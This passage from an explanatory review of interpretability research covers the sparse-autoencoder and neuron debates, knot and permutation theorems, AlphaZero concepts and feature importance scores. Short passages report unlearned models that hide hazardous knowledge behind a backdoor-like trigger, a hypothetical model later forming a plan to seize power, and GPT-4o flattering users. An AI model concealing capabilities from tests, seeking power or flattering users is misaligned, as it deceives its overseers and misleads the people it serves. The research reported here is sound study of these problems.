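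They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, more effort will not necessarily fix the problem, since a network may work well for reasons nobody can state briefly. They suggest settling for arguments about the typical case rather than the worst case. That would probably make longer calculations manageable but give less protection against rare failures, which are a large part of why people want a guarantee.

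Their networks also had a single layer and none of the ordinary neurons found in language models, and the task had a definite right answer. To prove something similar about a chatbot, somebody would first have to specify which conversations it will have and what counts as a good reply.

### Changing how a network generalises

Even an incomplete explanation may help developers change what a network relies on. For example, a network that diagnoses pneumonia partly by recognising the hospital may combine an X-ray's many clues to the hospital into one internal feature. Developers could then remove that feature instead of every clue. They could remove it from the finished classifier, as in work on sparse feature circuits. They could also keep removing it during further training, as in concept ablation fine-tuning, a method from 2025, so that the network has to reduce its loss in another way.

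The company Goodfire describes a more ambitious version of this aim in *intentional design*. It compares current training to a machine that runs without feedback, and wants developers to be able to see what a network is learning and correct it during training.

Any such method depends on finding the right internal feature. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activity as a combination of a few patterns from a long list. These patterns may be useful, but they leave out much of what the original model computes. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders then available into a language model usually made its predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

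In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model's behaviour with neurons worked about as well as methods that need training.

If developers have good examples of the behaviour they want to detect, they should probably train a classifier on them. Neurons are more attractive when there are no examples, which is likely for a kind of failure that nobody has seen yet. However, success on familiar harmful text does not show that neurons still work on unfamiliar inputs.

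The same work gives a more direct example of what a behavioural test can miss. Developers sometimes train a language model to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, until it fails questions about it. Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models trained this way and found that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The mechanism resembles a backdoor, a behaviour that only certain inputs set off. Such a model would look safe when tested on those inputs, but might still use the knowledge when an input doesn't trigger the hiding mechanism. An auditor also used neurons to help find behaviours that researchers had hidden in other models.

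### Are language models easier to read than people thought?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because superposition, in which unrelated features share neurons, seemed to make individual neurons impossible to interpret. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire disputed this in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata helped find the examples that popularised the idea of superposition, but now thinks researchers misread them.

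One neuron responds to both cats and cars. Cammarata now believes it detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Other neurons seem to expand from what they first detected. Cammarata describes one that at first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it responded to unrelated things.

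Cammarata also retrained the image network that contained the cat-and-car neuron, improving its design but keeping its size and training data the same. In the last layer, almost none of the original network's neurons were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100 per cent of the new network's.

The essay's main evidence for language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of the model's "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's output) have one main job. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one job, and the essay presents its whole argument as a working hypothesis.

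A companion paper makes more testable claims. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text to a few of its many groups of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activity in those groups raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using only the description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. The descriptions also made it possible to write new passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

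That last result is the most relevant to generalisation, because the descriptions made correct predictions about inputs outside the sample. But the predictions were about single neurons, and someone who can predict how each neuron behaves may still be unable to predict what the whole network will do. Loss also rose by 2.9 per cent on average, but it could have risen much more on a few unusual inputs, which may be the ones that matter for safety.

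inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested how far the sparsity result extends. The study measured how many neurons 23 open models have to keep on each token if their loss is to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token. The number also rose with size in the other three families of conventional models, though only 1.4-fold in one of them.

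These results do not refute Cammarata's estimate, since the study counted neurons without checking what they do. But they suggest that even if neurons were legible, researchers would still have a lot of work to do. If a single token involves 286,000 neurons, nobody can follow the computation by reading their descriptions one by one. Researchers would need reliable summaries, or AI agents to do much of the reading.

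The replies that MIT Technology Review gathered were mostly sceptical. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and does not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the leading models' inner workings. Neel Nanda, who led the modular addition study and now works at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

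Hilton's 0.01 per cent and Cammarata's 90 per cent could both be right because they measure different things. Most neurons could have a describable function even if researchers understood almost nothing about how a model carries out a long piece of reasoning. Hilton's question matters more for predicting how a model will generalise. Researchers could settle it with experiments in which they use an explanation to predict a large model's behaviour in an unfamiliar setting and record the prediction before running the model.

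Even a good explanation of what a model computes today could miss something the model would work out only later. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* quotes the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger on this point. A factory cleaning robot has no reason to plan for being in a jungle, and a model that has never had a chance to seize power may likewise have no plan to seize it. Inspecting the model would then reveal no such plan, but the model might still form one if the chance came.

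In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, published a year before the dispute, Potts (2025) defended the field but could not point to a success in AI safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its later training and its instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody analysed its internal workings to find or fix the problem. Potts would rely mainly on large teams of people and AIs trying to make a model fail, while investing in interpretability for when such tests stop working.

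## What have researchers learned about the world by interpreting a trained model?

People may want to interpret a model even if they never plan to rely on its predictions, because it may have found a pattern in its data that they had missed. Interpretation has helped mathematicians find new theorems, economists form a hypothesis about how judges treat defendants, and chess champions find moves they had overlooked. It usually gave them only a clue, and they had to work out what it meant. In the most convincing cases, they then confirmed the result without the model.

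### From a prediction to a clue

An informative model gives people something they can use beyond the case at hand. In Lipton's example, an adviser names a conference without saying why, and the student can use that answer only once. Suppose the adviser adds that the conference's reviewers like experiments with real users. The student can now choose a conference for her next paper herself. She can also combine the reason with something the adviser doesn't know, such as that she is about to run an experiment of this kind. Lipton notes that researchers sometimes have little use for the predictions and train a model mainly to explore the data and find structure in it.

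This treats the model as an instrument for detecting patterns. Suppose researchers want to know whether some measurements X are related to a quantity Y that takes a limited number of values. If X carried no information about Y, then on new cases no model could do better on average than always guessing the commonest value:

accuracy ≤ the largest value of P(Y = y)

So if a model clearly beats this limit on held-out cases, that is evidence that X and Y are related, even if nobody can follow the model's computation. Interpreting the model may then show which parts of X matter.

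Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, illustrate the idea with a relation that mathematicians already know. Suppose a model has to predict how many faces a solid such as a cube or pyramid has, given its edges, vertices, volume and surface area. The true rule is

faces = edges − vertices + 2

so a cube, with 12 edges and 8 vertices, has 6 faces. If the model predicts well and its predictions hardly depend on volume or surface area, a mathematician looking for the rule can concentrate on the other two quantities. A failure to predict is less informative, because there may be a pattern that is too complicated for that model to learn.

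### A theorem about knots

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians describe knots with invariants, quantities that stay the same however the loop is bent or stretched. Some invariants come from algebra, while others describe the geometry of the space around the knot. Mathematicians knew of few connections between the two kinds. Davies and colleagues suspected that the geometry would predict the signature, an algebraic invariant that is always a whole number.

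Researchers trained a neural network to predict a knot's signature from about a dozen geometric measurements. On held-out knots it was right 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance, and it was never off by more than 2. They then scored each measurement's importance by how much a small change in it affected the network's error.

Three measurements stood out, all describing the surface of a tube around the knot. This surface forms a parallelogram when cut open and laid flat. One side runs along the knot, and its length, λ, is the first measurement. The other side runs around the knot. A complex number μ gives its length and direction, and the real and imaginary parts of μ are the other two measurements.

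A new network that received only these three measurements did as well as the first. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) treats this as decisive evidence that the three hold almost all the information about the signature. But the other measurements could carry some of the same information, or information that neither network managed to use.

The importance scores did not give a formula. The mathematicians found one by thinking about the geometry, and called the new quantity the natural slope:

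slope = Re(λ/μ) = λ × Re(μ) / |μ|²

Here Re means the real part. The slope measures how far the parallelogram is from being a rectangle, and the signature is roughly half the slope. For example, one knot has λ = 27.72 and μ = −1.28 + 0.51i, which gives a slope of about −18.6. Half of that is −9.3, and the knot's signature is −8. A linear model that used only the slope was also right 78 per cent of the time.

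Davies and colleagues first conjectured that the error in this rule is limited by the volume of the space around the knot:

|2 × signature − slope| < c₁ × volume + c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. Several large data sets supported the conjecture. The researchers then tried to refute it by constructing about 36,000 knots of a special kind, and found counterexamples among them. The random knots had been a poor guide to these unusual ones, much as one hospital's X-rays can be a poor guide to another's.

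In the revised version, the limit also depends on the injectivity radius, which is small if the space around the knot is very narrow somewhere. Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, proved that for some constant c, every hyperbolic knot (the type they studied, which includes most knots) satisfies

|2 × signature − slope| < c × volume / (injectivity radius)³

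Because the proof does not depend on the network, unfaithful importance scores might have led the mathematicians to waste months on the wrong measurements, but not to a false theorem. A doctor who uses an explanation to decide whether to accept a diagnosis has no comparable proof, so an unfaithful explanation could lead to the wrong decision.

### Did the mathematicians need a neural network?

The computer scientist Ernest Davis argues in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021) that the network contributed little to the knot theorem. The problem had only about twelve inputs, millions of examples and a simple approximate relation, so conventional statistics would probably have been enough. People chose the measurements, invented the slope, looked for counterexamples and wrote the proof. Davis adds that everyone involved had an incentive to exaggerate the part AI played, because AI's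 involvement made the results famous.

Davis is probably right that a simpler method would have worked. But somebody would still have had to examine the simpler model to find out which measurements it used, so Davis's point is an argument against using a neural network, not against learning from models.

This is harder to say about the second result in the same research, which concerns permutations, the ways of reordering a list. Mathematicians can describe the relation between two permutations with a network of points and arrows (a graph) or with a short polynomial. A conjecture, 40 years old at the time, says that the graph alone determines the polynomial. Some of the graphs have 362,880 points, so their structure is hard to grasp intuitively.

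Davies and colleagues trained a neural network on these graphs, and it predicted the polynomial's coefficients with between 63 and 98 per cent accuracy. When they gave it a carefully chosen part of each graph instead, accuracy rose to at least 95.6 per cent for every coefficient. They then used importance scores to find the parts of each graph that most affected the predictions. One type of arrow, which stands for an "extremal reflection", appeared in these parts more often than they expected, although the network's input did not include the arrows' types.

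The mathematicians had not expected this and could not immediately explain it. When they investigated, they found that each graph splits naturally into two simpler parts, and they proved a formula for computing the polynomial from those parts. They also proposed a stronger statement that would settle the old conjecture. It held for about three million graphs, but they had not proved it when they published in 2021.

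Davis accepts that other statistical methods would not have done as well here, and that the mathematicians learned something new from the importance scores. This case is therefore better evidence for interpretation than the knot theorem, even though the latter is easier to explain. Davis still objects to saying that the network "guided intuition". In Davis's view, the mathematicians used it to find which features seemed important, and any intuitive understanding came from their own work.

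### What judges may see in a face

The knot network's inputs already had names, so a high importance score pointed to something a mathematician could think about. A score for one pixel in a photograph is much less useful. The economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan dealt with this problem in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), a study of how judges decide which defendants to jail before trial.

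Researchers trained an algorithm to predict whether defendants would be jailed, using only the pixels of their mugshots. It accounted for up to half of the variation in jailing decisions that was predictable from the available data. Something in the photographs was therefore related to who went to jail, but the algorithm did not describe what it was.

Ludwig and Mullainathan then produced pairs of artificial faces that looked similar but had different predicted chances of jail, and asked people to describe how they differed. They drew two hypotheses from the answers: that judges are less likely to jail defendants who look well-groomed, and less likely to jail those with heavier faces. To test these, they had other people rate real mugshots for both traits, and found that the ratings were associated with the judges' decisions. Race, other demographic facts and traits already known to psychologists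 did not explain the association.

This is weaker confirmation than a proof. The association does not depend on trusting the algorithm, because people gave the ratings and judges made the decisions. But it does not settle whether grooming itself causes judges to decide differently. The method also relies on people being able to describe what the algorithm uses. If they cannot easily describe it, they may name a more familiar trait that tends to occur with it.

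### Teaching grandmasters from AlphaZero

Researchers can use chess to test whether people can learn something from a model without putting it into words. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that simple probes could recover many human chess concepts from the program's network, even though it had never been trained on human games.

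Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not already have. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations of the game. The researchers took a continuation it preferred and compared it with worse ones. They looked for a pattern v in the network's activity z that was at least as strong at every step of the preferred line:

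v · z(preferred line) ≥ v · z(worse line)

Many patterns may satisfy this condition, so they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which leaves most entries at zero. They also looked for patterns that were weaker in the preferred line, since a good plan may work by avoiding something.

To find the useful patterns, the researchers collected other positions in which each pattern marked the better line of play, and used them to train an earlier version of AlphaZero that usually chose different moves there. They kept a pattern only if this version could learn from it, which ruled out 97.6 per cent of them. They then dropped 27.1 per cent of the rest because combinations of patterns from human games could describe them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games.

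Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, they went from 25 to 47 per cent correct. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two.

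In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke an enemy pawn into advancing, then moved it to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened the black king's position, so White could later give up the queen for two less valuable pieces and still have the better position. The sacrifice would have lost if the pawn had not advanced.

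The grandmasters seem to have learned something, but it is unclear whether they learned the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the second set of puzzles may have been easier, and that the players may have started to look for stranger moves. The student program learned more from positions that shared a concept than from random ones, but no grandmasters studied random positions for comparison. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's, so the test did not independently confirm that the moves were good. AlphaZero is strong enough at chess that it is reasonable to assume its moves are good, but scientists cannot usually assume that a model is right about nature.

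### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A model can detect a real pattern without representing the law behind it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. Newton's law of gravitation explains these orbits with one short formula:

force = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

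where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them.

The researchers then trained the network further to predict the force acting on a planet. Its predictions were poor, although the task should have been easy for a network that had organised what it learned around Newton's law. When the researchers searched for the formula that best described these predictions, they got one that made no physical sense, and different samples of solar systems gave different formulas.

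A network can predict a planet's next position without working out the force that bends its path, because the path is smooth and nearly repeats itself, so the network can simply continue the curve. Likewise, the astronomer Johannes Kepler accurately described the shapes of the planets' orbits decades before Newton explained them.

The experiment tests only what the network uses when it learns a related task, so some trace of the law might still exist elsewhere in the network. Other networks or training data might give a better result. But the experiment shows that researchers cannot assume an accurate model contains the simplest explanation of its data. Anyone who had taken the formula from this network as a law of nature would have been wrong. The knot researchers avoided this mistake because they used their network only to find the relevant measurements, then looked for the law themselves.

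### Is opacity what limits understanding?

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that the main obstacle to learning from a model is usually link uncertainty rather than opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon it is supposed to represent. If that evidence is strong, scientists can learn about the phenomenon from a model they understand only roughly.

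Sullivan argues, as Beisbart and Räz describe it, that someone who uses a program to calculate factorials (such as 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24) does not need to know how the programmer wrote it, provided that it calculates them correctly. Sullivan also discusses a network that identifies melanoma, a skin cancer, from images. Scientists know little about how the network works internally, but Sullivan argues that they know enough for it to improve their understanding of melanoma, as long as other evidence ties what the model does to the disease.

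Particle physics gives some support to this view. In *AI's black box problem*, Malone describes how physicists searching for the Higgs boson used machine learning to separate rare signs of the particle from similar but much more common events. Without it, they would have needed between 15 and 125 per cent more data to reach the same sensitivity. They already knew from theory what the signs should look like, so they could learn about the particle from the selected events without first understanding every step of the selection.

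The philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks disagree, arguing that scientists can understand a phenomenon only by means they find intelligible. On this view, a black box that reliably identifies cancerous tumours adds nothing to scientific understanding of tumours. The Higgs example fits this view because the understanding came from an intelligible theory and the algorithm only helped to test it.

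The comparison with factorials is also weak because the user of that program knows exactly what it calculates and doesn't know only the method, whereas people often don't know which pattern a trained network has learned to recognise. A melanoma network might respond to the lesion, or to a ruler that doctors tend to place beside suspicious lesions. Until scientists know which, they cannot say what evidence would connect the network to the disease. Beisbart and Räz mention a similar argument by Carlos Zednik and Hannes Boelsen, that explanation methods can help determine what a model is a model of.

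Link uncertainty and opacity therefore overlap, since reducing one often means reducing the other. Sullivan is still right that transparency alone is not enough, as the misleading weight on vaccination in Lipton's flu model shows. How much of a model people need to understand depends on the question. For example, the knot researchers only needed to know which inputs mattered, because the proof established the rest.

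### Solutions that physicists cannot understand

A model or program may find something true and useful that people fail to understand. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the result of every particle physics experiment. They think scientists would be glad to have it but would not be satisfied without understanding how it reached its predictions.

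Mario Krenn has spent years using AI programs to design physics experiments. In 2017 one design revealed a new way to entangle photons, or link particles of light so that measurements on them are correlated in ways that classical physics cannot explain. Working out why such a design worked usually took weeks. Krenn's group later built a program called Theseus, which represents each experiment as a graph and removes everything unnecessary. In one case the researchers could see at once why a solution worked, and they extended the idea to more complicated forms of entanglement. De Regt and Dieks would count this as understanding, because the researchers could foresee what the idea would do elsewhere without an exact calculation. The group gained this understanding by studying the program's solutions and didn't need to look inside the program.

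This approach has not always worked. Krenn and two other physicists used AI to design detectors for gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space produced by events such as colliding black holes. The AI produced more than a dozen designs that should, in theory, be more sensitive than existing human designs. Anyone with the right software can check the calculations, but after half a year of analysis, the physicists still did not understand the general idea that made the designs work.

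Krenn expects more cases like this and calls the prospect the "dystopia of future science". The phrase appears in an MIT Technology Review excerpt from a book by the journalist Grace Huckins, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026). Krenn considers such solutions unacceptable because the whole purpose of physics is to understand things from first principles. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medallists wrote that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, the real goal of mathematics.

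David Sutherland, a physicist at the University of Glasgow, is less troubled. He told Malone that it matters more that others can reproduce a model's results than that they can interpret them. That is a sensible priority when deciding whether to believe a result, but reproducing the detector calculations would not give Krenn what was missing, since nobody doubts that they are correct.

Krenn and Champion propose building a "Teacher AI" that explains such solutions to people with diagrams, new examples and exercises. They doubt that looking inside a powerful AI is the best way to learn from it, because people learn from one another by talking, not by examining each other's neurons. A fluent teacher could give a convincing but wrong explanation, as language models often do. Exercises would help expose such errors if something other than the teacher marked them. For example, physicists could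 use the explanation to predict how a change to a detector would affect its sensitivity, then check the prediction by calculating the answer with separate software.

According to the excerpt reported by Newsroom America, science has no obvious equivalent of the chess puzzles, and scientists would probably not be satisfied with methods they could not fully explain to colleagues. Detector design may be among the easier cases, because software can mark the exercises. In biology or medicine, checking a single prediction may take a laboratory experiment or a clinical trial.

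## What do feature importance scores measure?

A feature importance score measures how much one feature contributes to a model's predictions or to their accuracy. The mathematicians who studied knots used such scores to pick three measurements out of about a dozen. The many methods for computing these scores often rank the same features differently, largely because they measure different things. A well-chosen score can be good evidence that a feature carries information about the target, but it can be badly misleading if someone uses it to answer a different question.

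### Four ways to score a feature

To compute *permutation importance*, researchers shuffle one feature's values among the cases and measure how much worse the trained model predicts. In the school example, each pupil would get another pupil's Portuguese grade and keep all their other attributes.

permutation importance = average loss with the feature shuffled − average loss on the real data

*Conditional importance* uses the same formula, but the replacement value has to fit the case's other features. A pupil would get the Portuguese grade of someone with similar parents, age and so on. This removes only the information that the other features don't already contain.

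*Leave-one-covariate-out*, or LOCO, drops the feature and trains the model again ("covariate" is another word for feature):

LOCO importance = average loss of the model retrained without the feature − average loss of the full model

All three scores are based on accuracy, so computing them requires the true target values, preferably for held-out cases. Permutation and conditional importance describe one trained model. LOCO compares two models, so it comes closer to measuring a property of the data: how well anyone could predict the target without a given feature.

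*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are features, and v(S) is the value of a group of features S. A feature's Shapley value is the average amount it adds when it joins the group, over all the orders in which the d features could join:

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that does not contain feature j, and |S| is the number of features in the group. In the most common version, SHAP, v(S) is the model's average prediction when the features in S keep their values from the case being explained and the other features take values from randomly chosen cases.

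Suppose a model predicts pupils' maths grades from only their Portuguese grades and absences. Its average prediction is 10, and it predicts 14 for one pupil. If only her Portuguese grade is fixed, the average prediction is 13. If only her absences are fixed, it is 9. Her Portuguese grade therefore adds 3 points if it is fixed first and 14 − 9 = 5 if it is fixed second, so its SHAP value is the average of the two, 4. Her absences subtract 1 point if they are fixed first and add 1 if they are fixed second, so their SHAP value is 0. The two SHAP values add up to 4, the difference between the model's prediction for her and its average prediction.

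SHAP explains the model's output and doesn't require true answers. In *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) also define a version that describes the data by replacing the model with the true average of the target for each combination of feature values. A related method, SAGE, divides the model's accuracy, rather than a prediction, among the features.

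Researchers can also fill in the missing features with values taken only from cases that match on the features in S, rather than from any case. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two approaches agree only when the features are independent of one another. This is why the two methods that Chen and colleagues tried on health data gave different results for body mass index.

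A feature can affect a model's output without making the model more accurate. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) generated 20 features and a target that were all independent of one another, then trained a model on a small sample. The model overfitted to chance patterns in the sample. SHAP, which measures effects on output, showed which features the model was using. Permutation importance, which measures effects on accuracy, was about zero for every feature on new data, because none of them helped to predict the target. Both results are correct. An engineer debugging the model needs the SHAP values, but a scientist who used them to learn about the data would mistake noise for real relationships.

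### Two kinds of association

Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) ask in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* what importance scores can reveal about the process that produced the data. They distinguish unconditional association, where knowing a feature alone helps to predict the target, from conditional association, where the feature still helps once the other features are known. A doctor who wants to know which substances in the blood go along with a disease is asking about unconditional association. The doctor would need to look at conditional association to decide whether the hospital could stop measuring one of those substances without losing accuracy.

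A feature can have a conditional association with Y without an unconditional one, or the reverse. Suppose Y is the exclusive-or of two fair coin tosses, meaning it is 1 if exactly one coin lands heads and 0 otherwise. Someone who sees one coin has a 50 per cent chance of guessing Y, but someone who sees both knows it. Each coin therefore has a conditional association with Y and no unconditional one. For the opposite case, let Y equal X1 and let X2 be a copy of X1, such as the same height recorded in different units. X1 predicts Y perfectly on its own, but adds nothing for someone who knows X2.

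These examples also show why no single score can measure both kinds of association. A score for unconditional association must be zero for the coin and positive for the copied feature, while a score for conditional association must be the reverse.

Permutation importance can be large even when neither kind of association exists. Let X1 and Y be independent, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and let X2 again equal X1. Suppose the model predicts

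x1 − x2

On real data the prediction is always 0, which is the best possible prediction, and the average squared loss is the variance of Y, which is 1. After X1 is shuffled, the two terms no longer cancel. The error becomes Y − (shuffled X1) + X2, which combines three independent quantities, each with variance 1, so the loss rises to 3. X1 therefore gets an importance of 3 − 1 = 2, although it is unrelated to Y.

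Training can produce a model in which the effects of irrelevant features nearly cancel out. In a simulation by Ewald and colleagues, a linear model that explained 99.7 per cent of the variation in the target had learned the term 0.36x1 − 0.36x2 for two almost identical features unrelated to the target. Permutation importance wrongly marked both as relevant to the target.

The table gives the scores of X1 in all three examples, with squared error as the loss. In the copied-feature example, X1 has a variance of 1 and the model predicts x1. The first row is the reduction in loss from using X1 alone instead of a constant guess. The last row is X1's share when Shapley's formula divides the accuracy of the best possible predictions among the features.

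| Score of X1 | Exclusive-or | X2 copies X1 | Y unrelated, model x1 − x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from X1 alone | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Permutation importance | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Conditional importance | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| LOCO | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley share of accuracy | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0 |

The Shapley share is positive for both the coin and the copied feature. A positive value therefore means that X1 is informative on its own or in combination with some other features, but we can't tell from the value which is the case.

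### Why two methods rank bike-rental features differently

Real data usually mix these cases. Ewald and colleagues use 731 days of bike rental records with 12 features, such as temperature, season, humidity and day of the week. A random forest trained on these records explained 90 per cent of the variation in daily rentals on test data. Permutation importance and LOCO both ranked temperature and season among the six most important features, but they ordered the features differently.

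This is expected when features overlap. If the forest relies heavily on temperature, shuffling temperature makes its predictions much worse. But a forest retrained without temperature can get much of the same information from the season and the month, so the LOCO score can be small. Neither ranking is the only correct ranking of what matters for bike rentals. Someone deciding which measurement to drop should look at LOCO, and someone who can take only one measurement should look at how well each feature predicts on its own.

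Disagreements like this are common. Sarpong and Commey cite a study in which Krishna and colleagues compared six methods for explaining single predictions. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (identical rankings would give 1). When Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners how they chose between methods, most of the reasons were superficial, such as a method's publication year or whether its results matched what the person already believed. The second reason is worrying because people who choose a score that confirms their beliefs learn nothing from it.

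### Cases that could not exist

Shuffling also creates cases that could never occur. In the bike data, a January day might get a temperature from July. The training data had no days like that, so the forest's predictions for them are more or less arbitrary, and its errors on them count towards the importance of temperature.

A result in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) shows how little permutation importance takes account of the other features. For a linear model fitted by least squares, it comes to

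2 × (weight of the feature)² × (variance of the feature)

This formula gives the same score whether or not another feature carries the same information. With a weight of 1 and a variance of 1, it gives the misleading 2 from the table. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) calls methods that shuffle freely flawed because of such errors, and proposes restricted versions that reduce or eliminate them. Restricting the shuffling is good advice for learning about the data, but Molnar and colleagues point out that someone who wants to know how a model reacts to strange inputs may have a reason to create impossible cases.

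Conditional importance avoids the problem by keeping the replacement values realistic. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, give the example of predicting promotions from age and wealth, which tend to rise together. To isolate what wealth adds, researchers could swap wealth values only between people of the same age. With many features, though, two people rarely match on all the others, so researchers need another model to estimate plausible wealth values. LOCO also needs another model, trained without the feature. There seems to be no easy way to separate a feature from others that overlap with it.

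### Equally good models with different scores

Even a score that describes a model correctly may depend on which model the researchers happened to train. When X2 is a copy of X1, a model that predicts x1 and a model that predicts ½x1 + ½x2 always give the same answer. Yet permutation importance is 2 for X1 and 0 for X2 in the first model, and 0.5 for both in the second. Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022), in *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance*, note that two standard ways of training a regression lead to this difference, because lasso gives all the importance to one copy and ridge splits it equally. They also prove that if a score has all the properties that define SHAP and always gives the same importances for the data as for a model that predicts them perfectly, it must give every feature zero.

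The Rashomon set of almost equally accurate models, which Rudin used to argue for transparent ones, takes its name from Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. Fisher and colleagues propose reporting the range of a feature's importance across the whole set instead of its importance in one model. They measure importance as a ratio:

model reliance = loss with the feature shuffled / loss on the real data

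A value of 1 means the model does not rely on the feature, and a value of 2 means shuffling the feature doubles the loss.

They applied this to COMPAS, the commercial risk score that Rudin criticised. Since they could not inspect COMPAS, they trained models to imitate its scores for defendants in Broward County. Among models with a loss within about 10 per cent of a reference model's, reliance on race and sex together ranged from 1.00, which means no reliance, to 1.56. Reliance on age, prior offences and whether the charge was a felony, also taken together, ranged from 1.77 to 3.61, so every good model of this type relied on that group of variables.

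Applying these ranges to COMPAS itself requires assuming that some good imitation relies on each group of inputs as much as COMPAS does. The result also doesn't rule out racial bias in COMPAS. Fisher and colleagues point out that prior convictions can be a proxy for race, because the police arrest some racial groups at disproportionate rates.

The range can be very wide. In *CASHomon Sets*, Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026) looked at decision trees trained on COMPAS data that were almost as accurate as the best tree. They scaled the scores so that each tree's most important feature scored 1. The scores for two yes-or-no features about prior offences ranged from 0 to 1, which means that some good trees ignored a feature that others relied on most. This may be because the two features overlap, so a tree can use either. For one of them, most trees' scores were near 0 or 1, but when the comparison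 included neural networks and other types of model, many scores fell between 0.25 and 0.6.

Looking at more models of one type can still help. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compared feature rankings from the single best tree with rankings from at least 10,000 good ones, using a measure that is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. On a banking data set, the agreement was −0.22, so the best tree's ranking was slightly closer to the reverse of the larger set's ranking than to a match. Using the best 100 trees raised the agreement to 0.64. On most of the other data sets, the best tree's ranking agreed much more closely with the larger set's, but nobody could have known that without examining more trees.

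### Errors in the scores

Researchers compute importance scores from a limited number of cases and from models that are not perfect, and both cause errors. For LOCO, *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) proves that

estimated importance − true importance = (excess loss of the retrained model) − (excess loss of the full model) + sampling error

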